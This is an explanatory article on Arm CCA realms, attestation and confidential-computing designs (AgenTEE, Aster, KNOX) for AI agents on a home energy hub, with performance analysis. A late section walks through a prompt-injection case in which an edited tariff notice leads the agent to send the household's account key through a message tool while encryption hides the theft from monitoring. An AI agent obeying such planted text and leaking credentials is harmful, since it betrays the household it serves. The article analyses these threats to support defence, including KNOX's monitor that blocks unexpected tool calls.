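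CCA hardware stops normal software from reading realm memory but lets the realm world read normal memory, so only the monitor's address tables keep a malicious tool in a realm away from the household's files on Linux. Aster (Kuhne and colleagues), a version of Android's protected virtual machines for CCA, closes this gap with a second list that marks normal memory as inaccessible whenever the realm world runs. A realm used to sandbox tools should have this second list.

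Realms also don't guarantee that their code will run. *CAEC* (2025), a system for sharing memory between realms, assumes that the hypervisor will supply enough memory and processor time. A compromised Linux could stop running the heating agent in winter, so the frost thermostat has to run where Linux can't stop it. Linux also normally controls the relay and thermometer, so it could send the realm false temperatures or ignore its commands.

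### Attestation, step by step

The energy supplier won't send its pricing model to a hub without evidence that the hub has a realm. Attestation provides evidence that the supplier can check remotely.

1. When the hub starts, a part of the hardware that software can't change measures the firmware, and the firmware measures the monitor.
2. The monitor measures the supplier's realm as it loads. The program it loads can be public, because it doesn't contain the pricing model yet.
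3. The realm opens an encrypted connection to the supplier and sends a token from the monitor. The token contains the measurements and a digital signature whose key traces back to the chip.
4. The supplier checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the software it expects. It should also check that the token includes a random number it has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old token, and that the token belongs to this particular connection.
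5. If everything matches, the supplier sends the pricing model.

The supplier still has to trust the chip, the firmware and the monitor. It no longer has to trust Linux or the household.

The measurement in step 2 describes the realm only as it started. *Sharing is caring* (2026), on building workflows from components that don't trust each other, explains that a realm can also add measurements of later events. An agent runtime could record the hash of each generated schedule before running it, which would help an investigator work out which schedule left the boiler on.

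### AgenTEE: an agent split across realms

In April 2026, Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Dartmouth College presented AgenTEE, which applies all this to agents. It gives a separate realm to the agent runtime, to each third-party application and to the program that runs the language model. Different companies can own these parts, and each company sends its prompt, code or model weights only after attesting its own realm.

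The realms exchange messages through shared memory that Linux or Android can't read. *CAEC* provides this mechanism, and each realm checks the other's attestation before they connect. A 184-line Python module divides the shared memory into channels that carry messages in one direction at a time. However, the user's messages arrive through an ordinary app in the normal world, so the operating system can read them before they reach the agent. On the hub, a compromised Linux could read the family's requests and add others.

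AgenTEE's trust assumptions fit the companies better than the household. Users trust their own device, while the companies trust neither the device's operating system nor each other. Everyone trusts Arm's hardware and firmware. AgenTEE excludes physical attacks and side channels, which is hard to reconcile with its aim of protecting assets on devices that malicious users may control. Somebody who wants to copy the pricing model has the hub at home and plenty of time to open it. Aster's threat model includes attackers who probe the memory chips, and it relies on encryption to stop them, but its prototype could not enforce the encryption because the necessary hardware wasn't available.

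### What the tests measured

Abdollahi and colleagues had no chip with CCA either, so they used OpenCCA, a research system that runs CCA's software on older processors, on a small Arm board called the Radxa Rock 5B. This setup can be used to estimate how fast realms run, but not to test how well they protect what runs inside them.

The researchers built a chatbot and an agent that plans trips from a destination, a budget and a list of interests, and ran each with two models, GPT-2 Medium and Llama-3.2-1B. They compared two realms with two ordinary virtual machines and with two ordinary processes, and took the median of nine queries.

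| Agent and model | Processes | Virtual machines | Realms | Realms compared with processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.45 s | 96.29 s | 98.25 s | +5.1% |
| Chatbot, Llama-3.2-1B | 277.80 s | 284.90 s | 289.55 s | +4.2% |
| Trip planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.82 s | 168.99 s | 170.77 s | +4.2% |
| Trip planner, Llama-3.2-1B | 462.31 s | 473.26 s | 485.18 s | +4.9% |

The paper gives 4.08% for the last row, but its medians differ by 4.9%. Both figures are below the 5.15% in its abstract. In the chatbot test with Llama, using virtual machines added 7.1 of the 11.75 extra seconds, and making them realms added the other 4.65. Moving an agent from an ordinary virtual machine to a realm therefore seems to add little overhead.

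These figures cover exchanges between the agent and the model. No test timed a call to a tool in its own realm, the part of the design that matters most for isolating tools. The figures can't be used to estimate the delay such a call would add, because the model takes so long to answer. If each message took an extra tenth of a second, the chatbot's reply with Llama would take 0.03% longer, too small a difference to detect in nine queries, but a sensor reading that normally takes 10 milliseconds would take 11 times as long.

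Subtracting the model's median time from the median total doesn't reliably measure communication time. For the chatbot with GPT-2, the subtraction leaves 1.29 seconds with processes and 0.03 seconds with realms, which would mean that realms made communication faster. For the trip planner with Llama, it leaves 0.01 seconds with processes and 3.93 seconds with realms. The two medians may come from different queries, so these differences are probably mostly noise.

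Abdollahi and colleagues expect much shorter waits on current phones, and a planned extension to CCA would let realms use graphics processors and other accelerators. The fixed overhead of each message would then make up a larger share of the total time. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of protected hardware for agents, points out that a realm covers work on the main processor and doesn't by itself extend to the memory of a separate graphics card. Until the extension arrives, a hub that uses such a card for speed may therefore be less private.

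Aster's tests come closer to timing a tool, although they involved no agent. On the same type of board, Kuhne and colleagues ran four small programs that an app might call, including a generator of one-time passwords and a compiler. The programs took 2.2% longer on average in Aster than in an ordinary protected machine. The compiler, which is the most like an agent's coding tools, slowed by about 13%. Switching between worlds clears the processor's stored address translations, and a longer program has to look them up again more often.

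Starting the machine took about 2.8 seconds without CCA and 10.4 with Aster, and most of the extra time went to moving memory into the realm world. Creating a new realm for every generated schedule would therefore be a poor design. Aster also starts only machines that the device's manufacturer has approved, and a schedule that a model has just written can't have been approved. It makes more sense to keep one approved realm running and load each schedule into a WebAssembly sandbox inside it.

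### The first chips are for servers

CCA hardware now exists, but not in consumer products. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that Cobalt 200, its 132-core server processor, implements CCA. Microsoft opened a preview of virtual machines on these processors in June 2026 and made them more widely available in November (Nori, 2026, *How Arm Neoverse CSS-based Microsoft Cobalt 200 virtual machines accelerate cloud*). The preview announcement mentions encrypted memory but not realms, so it is unclear whether customers can create realms on these virtual machines.

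No phone or embedded board with CCA seems to be on sale. CCA is an optional part of Armv9.2, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Arm Introduces Its Confidential Compute Architecture*, so a phone with a new Arm processor may not have it. A hub maker that needs a TEE today has to use TrustZone for small services. It can also use protected virtual machines, despite their weaknesses, on Android devices that support them.

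### Who needs the secrecy?

Abdollahi and colleagues argue that agents handling proprietary assets on edge devices need hardware-backed confidentiality. They accept that ordinary process isolation is usually enough for a simple agent, such as one that fetches public news.

Abdollahi and colleagues' argument is sound given their starting point, because the operating system can read every process. They consider TEEs more practical than methods that compute on encrypted data, because programs in a TEE run at close to normal speed.

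The pricing model doesn't always have to be on the hub, which weakens the case for protecting it with hardware. The energy supplier could run the model on a server and send the hub 24 hourly prices a day, leaving nothing there to steal. Hardware protection becomes necessary when the model needs data that the household won't send out, or when it has to work without a network connection.

Abdollahi and colleagues also want to keep the prompt secret because a leaked prompt helps attackers write better prompt injections, but this is a weak reason to hide it from the operating system in particular. Even with a realm in place, an attacker who controls Linux on the hub can send the agent a false temperature or a forged request.

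A household that fears a bad tool, such as a downloaded valve driver, has a different problem and needs a sandbox. The Linux mechanisms described earlier or a WebAssembly runtime can provide one on hardware already on sale. An ordinary virtual machine adds a second barrier. Making that machine a realm adds little protection against the tool, and its secrecy can harm the household because neither the owner nor a malware scanner can look inside.

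Arm presents CCA as a way to make service providers unable to access customer data, rather than trusting them not to. On a home hub, the roles are reversed, because the household owns the machine but can't access a company's data on it.

Householders benefit if the realm holds their own secrets. As with TrustZone-M, malware that takes over the rest of the hub could misuse the key to the family's energy account but not copy it, provided the key reached the realm over an encrypted connection and never passed through Linux in readable form.

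### A realm runs a misled agent faithfully

Suppose the hub uses AgenTEE's design and all its hardware works perfectly, but somebody has edited the supplier's tariff notice to include the line from the earlier example that asks for the agent's stored credentials.

1. The agent's realm downloads the notice over an encrypted connection. Linux can't read or alter it on the way.
2. The runtime adds the notice to the context and passes it to the model's realm through protected memory.
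3. The model follows the added line and returns a well-formed call to the message tool, with the account key as the text.
4. The runtime passes the call to the messaging application in a third realm, which sends it over another encrypted connection.

Every attestation succeeds because all three realms run exactly the programs their owners approved, and the measurements don't cover the model's input. The realms protect the forged instruction from interference just as they would a genuine one. They also hide the theft, since a monitoring program on Linux would see only encrypted traffic.

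*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a review of earlier work. It lists six papers on systems that run agents in TEEs and finds that none of these systems checks for unauthorised tool calls. The paper's own system, also called KNOX, adds that check. It is a test environment in which regulators could observe an agent without seeing the model's weights.

A planner turns the user's request into an ordered list of expected tool calls before the agent reads anything from outside. KNOX adds the system calls that those tools may make, any regulations that apply and conditions for stopping. A separate program inside the TEE compares each action with this list, blocks anything that doesn't match and records the decision in a signed log. On the hub, a request to update the schedule might produce the list "fetch tariff, read temperature, load schedule". The call that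 sends the account key isn't on the list, so the program would block it even if the notice led the agent to attempt it.

The list of expected calls depends on the family's request. Duddu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only outside sources, so KNOX wouldn't help if a compromised Linux forged that request. An expected call can also carry a harmful value, such as a schedule with a target of 5 °C in January, so the relay's own limits and the frost thermostat are still necessary.

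Duddu and colleagues report that attestation adds less than 1% to the running time, but they measured this on a server with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. KNOX also uses a language model to judge whether an action complies with regulations, which would be slow on a hub that takes minutes to answer a question. Comparing a tool's name with a short list takes almost no computing power, though, and a hub could do that part without a TEE.
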